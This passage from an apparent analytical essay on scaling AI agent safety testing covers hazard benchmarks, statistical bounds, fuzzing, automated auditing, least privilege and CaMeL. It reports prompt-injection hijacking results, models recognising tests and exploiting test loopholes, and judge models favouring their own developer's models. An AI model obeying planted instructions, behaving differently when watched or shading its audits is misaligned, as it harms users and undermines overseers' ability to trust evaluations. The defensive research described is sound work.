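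The closest equivalent for agents comes from Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They took 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps and added up to four hazards to each:

- Someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task.
- Text planted in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
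- An action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it worked.

In one task, the user wants a new password for a payment app. A friend emails to suggest a different password, someone posing as the company sends a message asking for the new password, and another friend asks for it by text. The first attempt to change the password then returns an error. The agent has enough information to ignore the messages and check whether the change went through.

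Lia and Dipta ran 16 models on each task with no hazards, with each hazard alone and with all of them together. The average success rate fell from 69.5 percent without hazards to 31.3 percent with all of them. Collateral damage, meaning an irreversible effect outside the task, rose from 1.5 to 20.0 percent of runs.

The request to use another app caused collateral damage in 25.2 percent of runs by itself, so that rise doesn't show that the hazards were worse in combination. The hazards also overlapped in their effect on success. Separately, they lowered the success rate by amounts that add up to 67.3 percentage points, but all four together lowered it by only 38.2. Adding the separate results would therefore have overestimated the total loss.

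However, 18.9 percent of the failures in the combined runs did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Testing hazards one at a time could miss these failures. Lia and Dipta call the figure an upper bound because some of the mismatches come from chance. If an agent makes a certain mistake in half its runs, whether or not other hazards are present, half of those mistakes will have no match in a single comparison run. The figure covers the 13 models they ran four times on each task.

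At least four-fifths of the failures therefore also appeared with one hazard alone, roughly as experience with ordinary software would suggest. But Lia and Dipta tested only six of the 16 possible combinations of four hazards and left out all the pairs and triples, so their results can't show how many hazards a new failure needs. They also told the agents never to ask anyone for confirmation, which removed an obvious way to deal with a suspicious request.

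More capable models lost more when hazards were added. The five that did best without hazards lost 46.7 percentage points on average, compared with 24.5 for the five that did worst. One reason is that the stronger models had more successes to lose. Another is that they came across more of the planted messages, so a strong agent may fail a test that a weak one passes by never opening an email. One exception was GPT-6 Astra, which fell only from 90.8 to 72.5 percent and had the best score with all the hazards present.

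A more basic limitation of covering arrays for agents is that someone has to list the settings. Nobody who thought of email and web browsing as separate tools would have listed "can reset passwords" as a setting. NIST notes that tests can't detect a fault if they leave out the settings that cause it. The agent also chooses its own steps once testers have set up the situation, so a more capable agent may take a path that the array doesn't include.

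Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and note that a thousand test inputs are of little use if nobody knows what the right outputs are. A program that crashes has clearly failed, but deciding whether an assistant's reply to a client was too blunt is harder. An array of 13 situations doesn't make any of those decisions easier.

### Sampling ordinary use

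Testers who can't list the relevant settings can draw tasks at random from real use. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time, the chance that it gets through N runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05

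N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To rule out a rate of one in a million, they need about 3 million clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

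The formula doesn't include the number of tools or the length of the plans, so an agent with four hundred tools needs no more clean runs than an agent with four to meet the same limit on its failure rate. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that testing must grow with the action space.

But the limit itself should become stricter as agents grow more capable. Suppose an agent carries out T tasks, each failure does an average amount of harm H, and people will accept a total expected harm of L. The failure rate then has to stay below L/(TH), so the number of clean runs is

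N ≈ 3TH / L

An agent that does four times as many tasks, with three times as much harm per failure, needs 12 times as many clean runs. The testing required therefore rises in proportion to both use and severity. This is slower than combinatorial growth, but testing still takes a lot of machine time. If each run takes ten minutes, 3 million runs take 57 years one after another, or three weeks on a thousand machines. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes a thousand times as many runs.

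The rule can also make a covering array more reliable. One clean run of each of the 13 tests would be weak evidence about an agent that fails unpredictably. If the agent passed all 299 runs of a test, we could be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time in that situation. Running all 13 tests that many times would take about 3,900 runs.

All this assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. They usually come from past use, while people keep giving agents new tools and harder jobs. A clean record also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and further training or a new tool can make it out of date. Anthropic's early tests of Claude Mythos Preview were a poor sample because they did not closely reproduce the long sessions in which its significant incidents occurred. Three million more runs of the same tests would have made the results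 more precise without correcting this problem.

### Forecasting beyond the tests

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extracts more information by estimating how close each test came to failing. A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still comply once in ten thousand attempts. The probability that it complies, which the paper calls the *elicitation probability*, varies with the wording of the request.

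Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* requests, then −ln *p* falls roughly as a power of *n*. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values in a test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. In powers of ten, the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

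| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failures, but the forecast gives warning of trouble at larger scales.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They made forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of a specific harmful answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler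 statistical model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, although it is much better than having no estimate. The forecasts also depend on which ten requests happen to rank highest. To estimate a small probability that an agent will go wrong, testers may have to repeat a long task many times. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments because they were looking for a specific piece of text, whose probability they could read directly from the model.

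The method also assumes, as the rule of three does, that later requests will be of the same kind as those tested. Jones and colleagues studied the effect of more requests of the same kind, and they note that users may put a model to new uses and that attackers may change what they ask. Forecasting helps with a known behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test, but testers have to name the behaviour before they can measure it.

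### The rising price of discovery

Red teams want to find failure modes that nobody has named. They can't know how many they have missed, but they can estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new one. The method is *Good-Turing estimation*, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed from their wartime codebreaking. If *n* runs have revealed various behaviours, and *f*<sub>1</sub> of these behaviours appeared exactly once, then

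chance that the next run shows something new ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

To see why, suppose we set aside one run and compare it with the others. Its behaviour is new only if that behaviour appeared exactly once in all the runs, which is true for a share *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* of them. The next run is in much the same position as the one set aside. If 1,000 runs include 12 behaviours seen only once, the next run has about a 1.2 percent chance of showing a new one.

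*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program to find its faults. Ecologists use the same mathematics to estimate how many species they have yet to find in a rainforest. If no behaviour seen so far is harmful, the next run can do harm only by showing a new behaviour, so the estimated chance of a new behaviour is also a rough ceiling on the risk of harm. Böhme tested the approach on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found it reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on what earlier ones had revealed, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

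A fuzzer can record which path through the code an input takes, but it is less clear what should count as a new behaviour for an agent. Two emails that reveal the same secret in different words are probably one failure mode, but an email and a calendar invitation that reveal it might be two. If testers make their categories too broad, they will undercount the behaviours seen only once, and they can miss a harmful variant in a category they consider safe.

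The estimate usually falls as testing continues, and each discovery then takes more testing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this with more than four years of computing time on nearly 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same faults. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find the same vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But for each further fault a tester wants to find in the same amount of time, the number of machines has to be multiplied again.

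Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds nothing new with 25,000 machines and then finds five critical bugs with 2.5 million. After the company fixes these, an attacker with the same software and 250 million machines would find at most five more. They calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timing of real runs, and assumed that the machines coordinate perfectly. In practice, finding the same number of bugs would take more machines.

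The cost increases because some faults are much harder to trigger than others. Suppose a program has one fault that a random test triggers with probability 1/10, another with probability 1/100, another with 1/1,000 and so on without end. The expected number of faults found is then 2.7 after 1,000 tests, 3.7 after 10,000 and 4.7 after 100,000, so each extra fault takes ten times as many tests. AI systems that write and run tests can lower the cost of each test, but they would have to lower it tenfold for every further fault to keep total spending from rising.

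In the same example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests finds only one more fault, but it reduces the chance that the next random test reveals a new one from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 21,000. This removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk in ordinary use. A long list of unknown failure modes can therefore be fairly harmless if they are rare enough and none of them is catastrophic.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, in one of the programs Böhme and Falk tested, discoveries followed a regular trend and then suddenly sped up, perhaps because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the code. Giving an agent a new tool could have a similar effect, so testers can't assume that the trend so far will continue. Second, *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2016), which analysed 363 distinct bugs from 60,000 fuzzing runs, concludes that different searchers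 are likely to find different vulnerabilities, so an attacker may find one that the developers would have needed years to reach.

### When an attacker chooses the input

An agent's failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack. Suppose some phrase makes the office assistant forward its user's mail, and appears in one in a billion ordinary messages. Three million test runs on ordinary messages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message they send.

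The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), demonstrated the problem in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes prompt injection tests on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was a top performer on AgentDojo, an existing test set, where the strongest standard attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then developed attacks specifically for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

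The agent and its tools had not changed. The low failure rate had measured resistance to attacks the agent's developers could already have known about. The testers developed the new attacks in only one simulated workplace, but the attacks also worked in three others, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80 percent rate suggests that some attacks nearly always failed in certain situations, while others eventually succeeded. Averages can hide such differences, and CAISI recommends reporting each harmful task separately because sending a harmless email matters much less than running a malicious program.

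A later contest had a similar outcome. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked much more often than others, and the differences did not consistently follow capability.

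In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations. Testers may therefore be able to develop attacks against the most robust model and reuse them widely, instead of starting again for each agent. If the underlying weaknesses are few, fixing one could also block many attacks.

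When an agent faces attackers, the amount of testing it needs depends less on how many tools it has than on how hard the attackers will search for weaknesses. Developers need to search at least as well as the attackers, and search again when new kinds of attack appear. A larger action space gives attackers more places to hide instructions and more to gain from a successful attack. CAISI added tests of whether an agent could be hijacked to run an untrusted program, send away a user's files or write personalised scam emails, and the agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three.

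### When the agent recognises the test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by the policy group ARI, describes the same problem as a major complication for work on misalignment.

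A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the failure rate in real use, and suppose an agent recognises a fraction *r* of tests and never fails in those. The measured failure rate is then

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *p*

If an agent behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 29 percent of tests, its real failure rate is 1.4 times the measured one. If it recognises 99 percent, the real rate is 100 times the measured one, and if it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show how it behaves in use. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in 29 percent of transcripts, but that doesn't mean it behaved differently as a result.

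More tests of the same kind make the measured rate more precise but don't bring it closer to the real rate. To reduce this error, testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise, which probably becomes more difficult as agents get better at noticing small inconsistencies. Greater capability therefore makes testing harder even if the agent's tools stay the same.

Tests can mislead even when the agent doesn't know it is being tested. Standard tests limit how much computation an agent may use. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising this limit changes the agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A user who allows more computation than the testers did may therefore get an agent that can do things nobody has tested.

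Developers can narrow the gap between tests and use by measuring real use. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live requests, so that developers can see how close a deployed model is to some unwanted behaviour and update the forecast as use changes. This would remove much of the doubt about whether the sample is representative. But the agent would already be in use, and developers would need to notice a warning and act before the first serious failure.

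## Whether safety work can keep pace with capability

Premise 5 is that the effort safety requires rises faster than capability. To check this, we need a unit for each, and the answer can depend on which units we choose.

### Points and hours

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. By contrast, METR estimated that its time horizon measure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line.

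Suppose the safety work needed for the best agents doubles every year, starting with ten researchers for GPT-5. That model scores 150 on the ECI and has a time horizon of about 2.3 hours. If both trends continued, the next three years would look like this:

| Year | ECI | Time horizon (hours) | Researchers needed | Researchers added for the last 14 points | Researchers per hour of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
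| 0 | 150 | 2.3 | 10 | | 4.4 |
| 1 | 164 | 7.5 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 178 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 192 | 81 | 80 | 40 | 1.0 |

The research effort needed grows faster than capability if capability is measured in ECI points, because each 14-point step takes twice as many extra researchers as the one before. With the same researchers and agents, effort grows more slowly than capability if capability is measured in hours.

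Neither the ECI nor the time horizon is the natural scale for capability. Epoch AI's table gives a margin of error for every ECI score except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (exactly 130) and GPT-5 (exactly 150), which suggests that Epoch AI set these two scores by convention. On another scale that Epoch AI built by combining tests, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year. To compare the ECI with time horizons, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon, which makes its growth roughly linear too. Effort that doubles every year then grows faster than both measures, but only because the logarithm counts each doubling of the horizon as an equal step. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not have confirmed the last two rows of the table.

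### Effort as the number of tools doubles

We can compare safety work with capability by counting an agent's tools and the days of safety work they require. Suppose an agent has *T* tools, and every pair of tools has one failure mode, which takes a day to fix. Fixing the failures one at a time takes *T*(*T* − 1)/2 days. If the failures fall into classes, one per tool, and a five-day fix deals with a whole class, the work takes 5*T* days. If a single principle prevents all the failures and takes 300 days to develop, the work takes 300 days regardless of *T*.

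A real principle will probably not prevent every failure. The last column shows the case where it prevents 90 percent of the failures and developers fix the rest one by one.

| Tools | One fix per failure mode | One fix per class | One principle | Principle with 10% gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 days | 50 | 300 | 305 |
| 20 | 190 | 100 | 300 | 319 |
| 40 | 780 | 200 | 300 | 378 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 400 | 300 | 616 |
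| 160 | 12,720 | 800 | 300 | 1,572 |

With ten tools, the principle takes more than six times as much work as the separate fixes, so the developer of a simple agent has little reason to look for one. The principle starts to save work at about 25 tools.

The last column hardly changes at first, but from 78 tools onwards the leftover failures take more work than the principle did. In the long run this column grows in proportion to the first and is a tenth as large. To keep the leftover work constant, developers would have to cut the share of failures that the principle misses to about a quarter of its previous value each time the number of tools doubled. So premise 5 can be true even if safety training generalises well, unless it also generalises better as agents gain tools. Results from the experiments on training with principles ranged from weak transfer to almost complete success, so they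 don't settle the matter.

### Safety tax functions

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) proposes measuring capability and safety by the investment in each, in a common unit such as dollars or researcher-months. The *safety tax* is the investment in safety divided by the investment in capability. Required safety grows "faster than capability" when this tax rises. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a constant tax is a line at 45 degrees, and premise 5 amounts to saying that the curve of required safety is steeper.

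Some problems are *once-and-done*. After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could do the same for much larger buildings. Other problems are *ongoing*, such as computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology creates new openings for attack. Cotton-Barratt suspects that most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, for instance, but they still make every message slightly longer.

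If each tool in the previous example takes 100 days to build, the four ways of working give these safety taxes:

| Tools | One fix per failure mode | One fix per class | One principle | Principle with 10% gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 5% | 30% | 30.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 5% | 15% | 16.0% |
| 40 | 19.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| 80 | 39.5% | 5% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 160 | 79.5% | 5% | 1.9% | 9.8% |

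Only the first column fits premise 5 throughout. In the last column the tax falls for three doublings and then starts to rise, so a developer who extrapolated from the early figures would be badly wrong.

Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, expects that the tax will usually climb to a peak and then settle at a lower level. Weak technologies need little safety work, and mature ones need only routine work because the research is finished. In between, people have to pay for both research and routine work. For AI, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, premise 5 holds only for a stage of development, though that stage may be the dangerous one. How well people cope would depend mostly on how high the peak is, and then on how suddenly it arrives. A tax that never exceeded 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to pay, while one of 1,000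 times the spending on capability would need very serious coordination.

Each level of risk that people might accept also has its own curve. These curves are farther apart when a problem is poorly understood, as AI safety may be. A company that pays a 10 percent tax may therefore have little idea how much risk remains.

Measuring the tax by inputs has its own drawback, because the tax can change even if the agents stay the same. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If the cost of safety work stayed the same, the tax on an agent of a given ability, measured relative to the cost of its training compute, would rise about sixfold in a year. To plot the tax across models, developers would also have to hold risk constant from one model to the next, but Anthropic's own risk rating rose in August 2026.

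### Automated auditing

The discussion so far has left out how much effort is available for safety work. AI systems now do some of the testing and research, so that effort can also grow with capability.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that automates much of an alignment test. A researcher briefly describes a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the tools and their results, and adapts to the tested model's responses. A judge model scores the conversation. A pilot with 111 scenarios, 14 tested models and five auditors produced 7,770 conversations, which would take a person about 1,300 hours to read at ten minutes each. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

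Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present *Bloom*, a companion to Petri, which searches for unexpected behaviours. Bloom measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. Within a few days, the researchers produced tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, and results for 16 models. To check the tool, they instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with unaltered versions. Bloom told the two apart in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed just as much.

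The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. But the results depended on which model ran the conversations. For one of the odd behaviours, the gap between altered and unaltered models was about six points on a ten-point scale when most models ran the conversations, but only one point when GPT-5 did. A low score from an automated test may therefore mean that the model running the test was unsuitable.

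A test that originally took more than an afternoon to build took Anthropic about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri. This comparison exaggerates the time saved, since the researchers already knew what they wanted to test. People still have to think of the scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 of them and reports that brainstorming is most of the work of writing them.

That limits the overall gain. Suppose ideas and final checks take 20 percent of the researchers' time and everything else becomes 16 times faster. The whole job then becomes only four times faster, because

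1 / (0.2 + 0.8/16) = 4

Even if everything else took no time at all, the job would be only five times faster. The limit is looser if a larger quantity of automated work can partly make up for scarce human work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, unlimited computing power can multiply the output of human researchers by at most

(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>

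Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one kind of work substitutes for another. If σ is 0.61, the paper's value, and AI does 80 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 62 instead of five. Nobody knows whether kinds of work substitute for each other that easily in safety research. A million extra test runs may be a poor substitute for human work if the scarce part of that work is noticing a kind of failure that no one has thought of.

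### Testers who are weaker than their targets

A tester's ability relative to the model it tests also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 600 pairings in which one model tried to get harmful answers out of another. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Success depended mainly on the capability gap between attacker and target, and it dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

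They measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Exam scores bunch up near 100 percent, so they converted each score *p* to logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Their typical curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

To forecast how human testers will do, they assumed that a person would score 89.8 percent on the exam:

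| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for a human tester |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

A falling success rate could mean that the targets have fewer weaknesses, but it could also mean that people can no longer find weaknesses that a stronger attacker would. On this curve, testers who improve as fast as their targets keep the same success rate. Developers would therefore need testers about as capable as the model under test. For a company's newest model, the only tester that capable may be the model itself.

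The forecast is less certain than the curve. It relies on an exam score as a measure of skill at finding weaknesses, and on the assumption that people attack in the same few ways as the models in the study. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people learn from each discovery and apply it elsewhere. In CAISI's later contest, human participants still succeeded against all 13 leading models, although they were hijacking agents rather than asking for harmful answers. Safety training can also change how robust a model is at a given exam score. Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than their scores would predict, perhaps partly because some were so cautious that they also refused harmless requests.

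### AI that chooses experiments

Research involves deciding which experiment is worth doing next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models on eight AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and their best attempt set the standard.

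Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.4 times. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

The rate of progress again depends on how it is measured. The leading models' efficiency in computing time has doubled every three months since December 2025, a rate of 16-fold a year. Their performance, measured by the quality of their final results, has doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 77 percent a year.

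Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found only components that already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Rarely repeating experiments would be a serious weakness in safety testing, because agents can be erratic.

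We can roughly compare how much AI increases research effort with how fast safety work grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates that if AI had made researchers four times as productive, research effort would have risen by about 9 percent per ECI point, though it considers the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate. At 14 points a year, 9 percent per point compounds to a little over threefold. If the number of tools agents have doubled every year, the work would double if each class of failures needed one fix, and quadruple if each pair of tools needed one. Safety researchers who gained a little over threefold a year could keep up in the first case but not in the second.

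However, the same AI systems also help with capability research. If they speed up both kinds of work equally, new tools arrive sooner and the safety tax stays the same. Safety work catches up with capability research only if AI helps it more, and there is some reason to expect the reverse.

### Where human judgement is the bottleneck

AI is most useful for research when a score quickly shows whether an idea worked. Every TasteVal problem has such a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Capability researchers often have a clear score to improve, but safety researchers often don't, because they are trying to find out whether a model is deceiving them or what a future system might do.

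*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a part of safety research that has no such score. Experienced researchers rated proposals for AI safety projects, and models had to say which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, though they are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

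The study measured agreement with people, not whether the projects would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also have scored badly. Human judgement is an unreliable standard here, since the researchers agreed with each other only about 53 percent of the time before they discussed their differences. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77 percent by adding a discussion and keeping only confident, clear-cut preferences. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Still, the contrast with TasteVal suggests that AI will speed up the measurable parts of safety work first and leave people to decide what is worth measuring.

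### Helpers with the same flaws

An AI auditor may miss flaws that it shares with the model it is auditing. The Petri pilot found slight evidence that judges favour models from the same developer. GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. METR faced a similar difficulty after the Hugging Face incident, when it relied on one of the models involved to read the transcripts.

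Shared flaws greatly reduce the value of extra checks. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of failures, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, together they miss just over 5 percent. Adding eight more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring the miss rate below 5 percent. Using models from several companies helps only if their blind spots differ.

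The way auditors write also makes their tests easier to recognise. Anthropic found that the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in messages written by Petri's auditor as in messages from real users. Petri 2.0 introduced more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47 percent in how often Claude models said they were being tested. But they also made the temptations to misbehave less obvious, so some models may have looked better behaved only because they didn't notice them.

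### Failures that allow no second attempt

Most safety work assumes that developers can learn from failures. If the effort required doubles every year and the effort available follows the same curve three months late, the available effort is always about 16 percent short. When people can repair the failures, this shortfall leads to some avoidable damage and a backlog of work. But having enough effort three months later doesn't help with a failure that people can't undo, such as permanently losing control of a very capable system.

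Developers can't rely on fixing failures one at a time if they would learn of a failure like this only when it happened. They would need a principle, a test or a restriction that worked the first time. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may be possible only after a certain capability exists, and that some may take time to think through. AI helpers can run many experiments at once, but they can't always shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Jaffe and Sherburn draw the same distinction for computing power, where a larger cluster allows more experiments per round and a longer run allows more rounds of learning. If capability arrives quickly, the number of rounds may limit safety work before the number of helpers does.

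## Limiting an agent's tools and permissions

Developers can restrict what an agent can do before they know how it will fail. An AI office assistant that can't send messages can't send a harmful one, whatever might have led it to try. If developers withhold new ways to act as fast as agents become able to use them, the range of actions agents can actually take stops growing, and safety work no longer has to advance faster than capability. These restrictions also prevent agents from doing useful work that requires the withheld actions.

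### Least privilege

Computer security has relied on limiting permissions for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that every program and user work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which is the number that worries people who call the growth of the action space combinatorial.

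Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless someone had explicitly granted it. An *allowlist* follows this rule by naming what an agent may do, while a *blocklist* permits everything except what it names. Both will contain mistakes, but an omission from an allowlist is likely to be easier to notice. If the office assistant may write only to 20 listed colleagues and somebody forgets the 21st, that colleague will complain and can be added. If it may write to anyone except 500 known fraudsters, it can email a 501st, perhaps without anyone noticing. A blocklist also leaves the agent free to use the nearest unblocked strategy.

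Developers usually combine lists with other limits. *Isolation* confines an agent to an environment, often called a sandbox, from which it can't reach other machines. Restricting an agent to reversible actions, such as archiving mail instead of deleting it, lets people undo its mistakes. Developers can also require the agent to get a person's approval before it takes a risky step. Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these limits. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files freely because this changes nothing, and lets it edit files inside the user's project because people can review the edits in the version history. Shell commands and web requests usually need a check first.

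Granting or withholding a whole tool is only the crudest way to apply least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes five levels, which would look like this for the office assistant:

| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | No code tool unless the task involves a calculation |
| Whether this step needs the tool | No sending until the user has asked for a reply |
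| The details of the action | Mail goes only to the person who asked the question |
| The data that comes back | The assistant sees an invoice's total but not the bank details |
| What the agent can delegate | A helper agent that looks up trains can't open the mailbox |

### The office assistant under limits

Much of the danger comes from an assistant that can both read text from strangers and send messages. A stranger can email it an instruction to forward the latest invoices, and it may obey. Removing either ability prevents this, but the assistant needs both to do its whole job.

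| Limit | Harm that vanishes | Work that vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads mail, sends nothing | Leaked invoices, rude replies | Answering anyone |
| Sends what the user dictates, reads no mail or web pages | Orders hidden in messages | Answering anyone unless the user reads the mail first |
| Reads mail, writes drafts for the user to send | Mail that the user hasn't seen | Replies while the user is away |
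| Reads mail, sends only to 20 colleagues | Invoices sent to strangers | Replies to new clients |
| Reads and sends, with a ten-minute delay | Mistakes the user notices in time | Urgent replies |

The first limit works only if "sends nothing" covers every tool. A web browser also sends information. An assistant can request a web address that contains the text of an invoice, and the site's owner will find that text in the site's records. A program with network access can do the same. The password reset also remains possible if the assistant loses only its send tool, since it requires only reading mail and browsing. To remove these harms, the designers would have to restrict the browser to approved sites and cut the code tool off from the network. The assistant could then no longer look up a train on an unapproved site.

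When restrictions stop an assistant from finishing a task, the user can recover some of the lost work by doing part of it. An assistant limited to drafts can still read a stranger's question and write a reply, which the user checks in a few seconds. This is worthwhile for ten messages a day, but not for a thousand.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An assistant could keep both abilities if the text it reads had no influence over what it does. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in 2025 to achieve this. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with a plan that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting at three:

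1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. At the second step, the interpreter passes the chat messages to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools, and all it can return is an address.
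4. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Security engineers call these tags capabilities, a different sense of the word from an agent's abilities.
5. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy examines the tags and allows or refuses the call.

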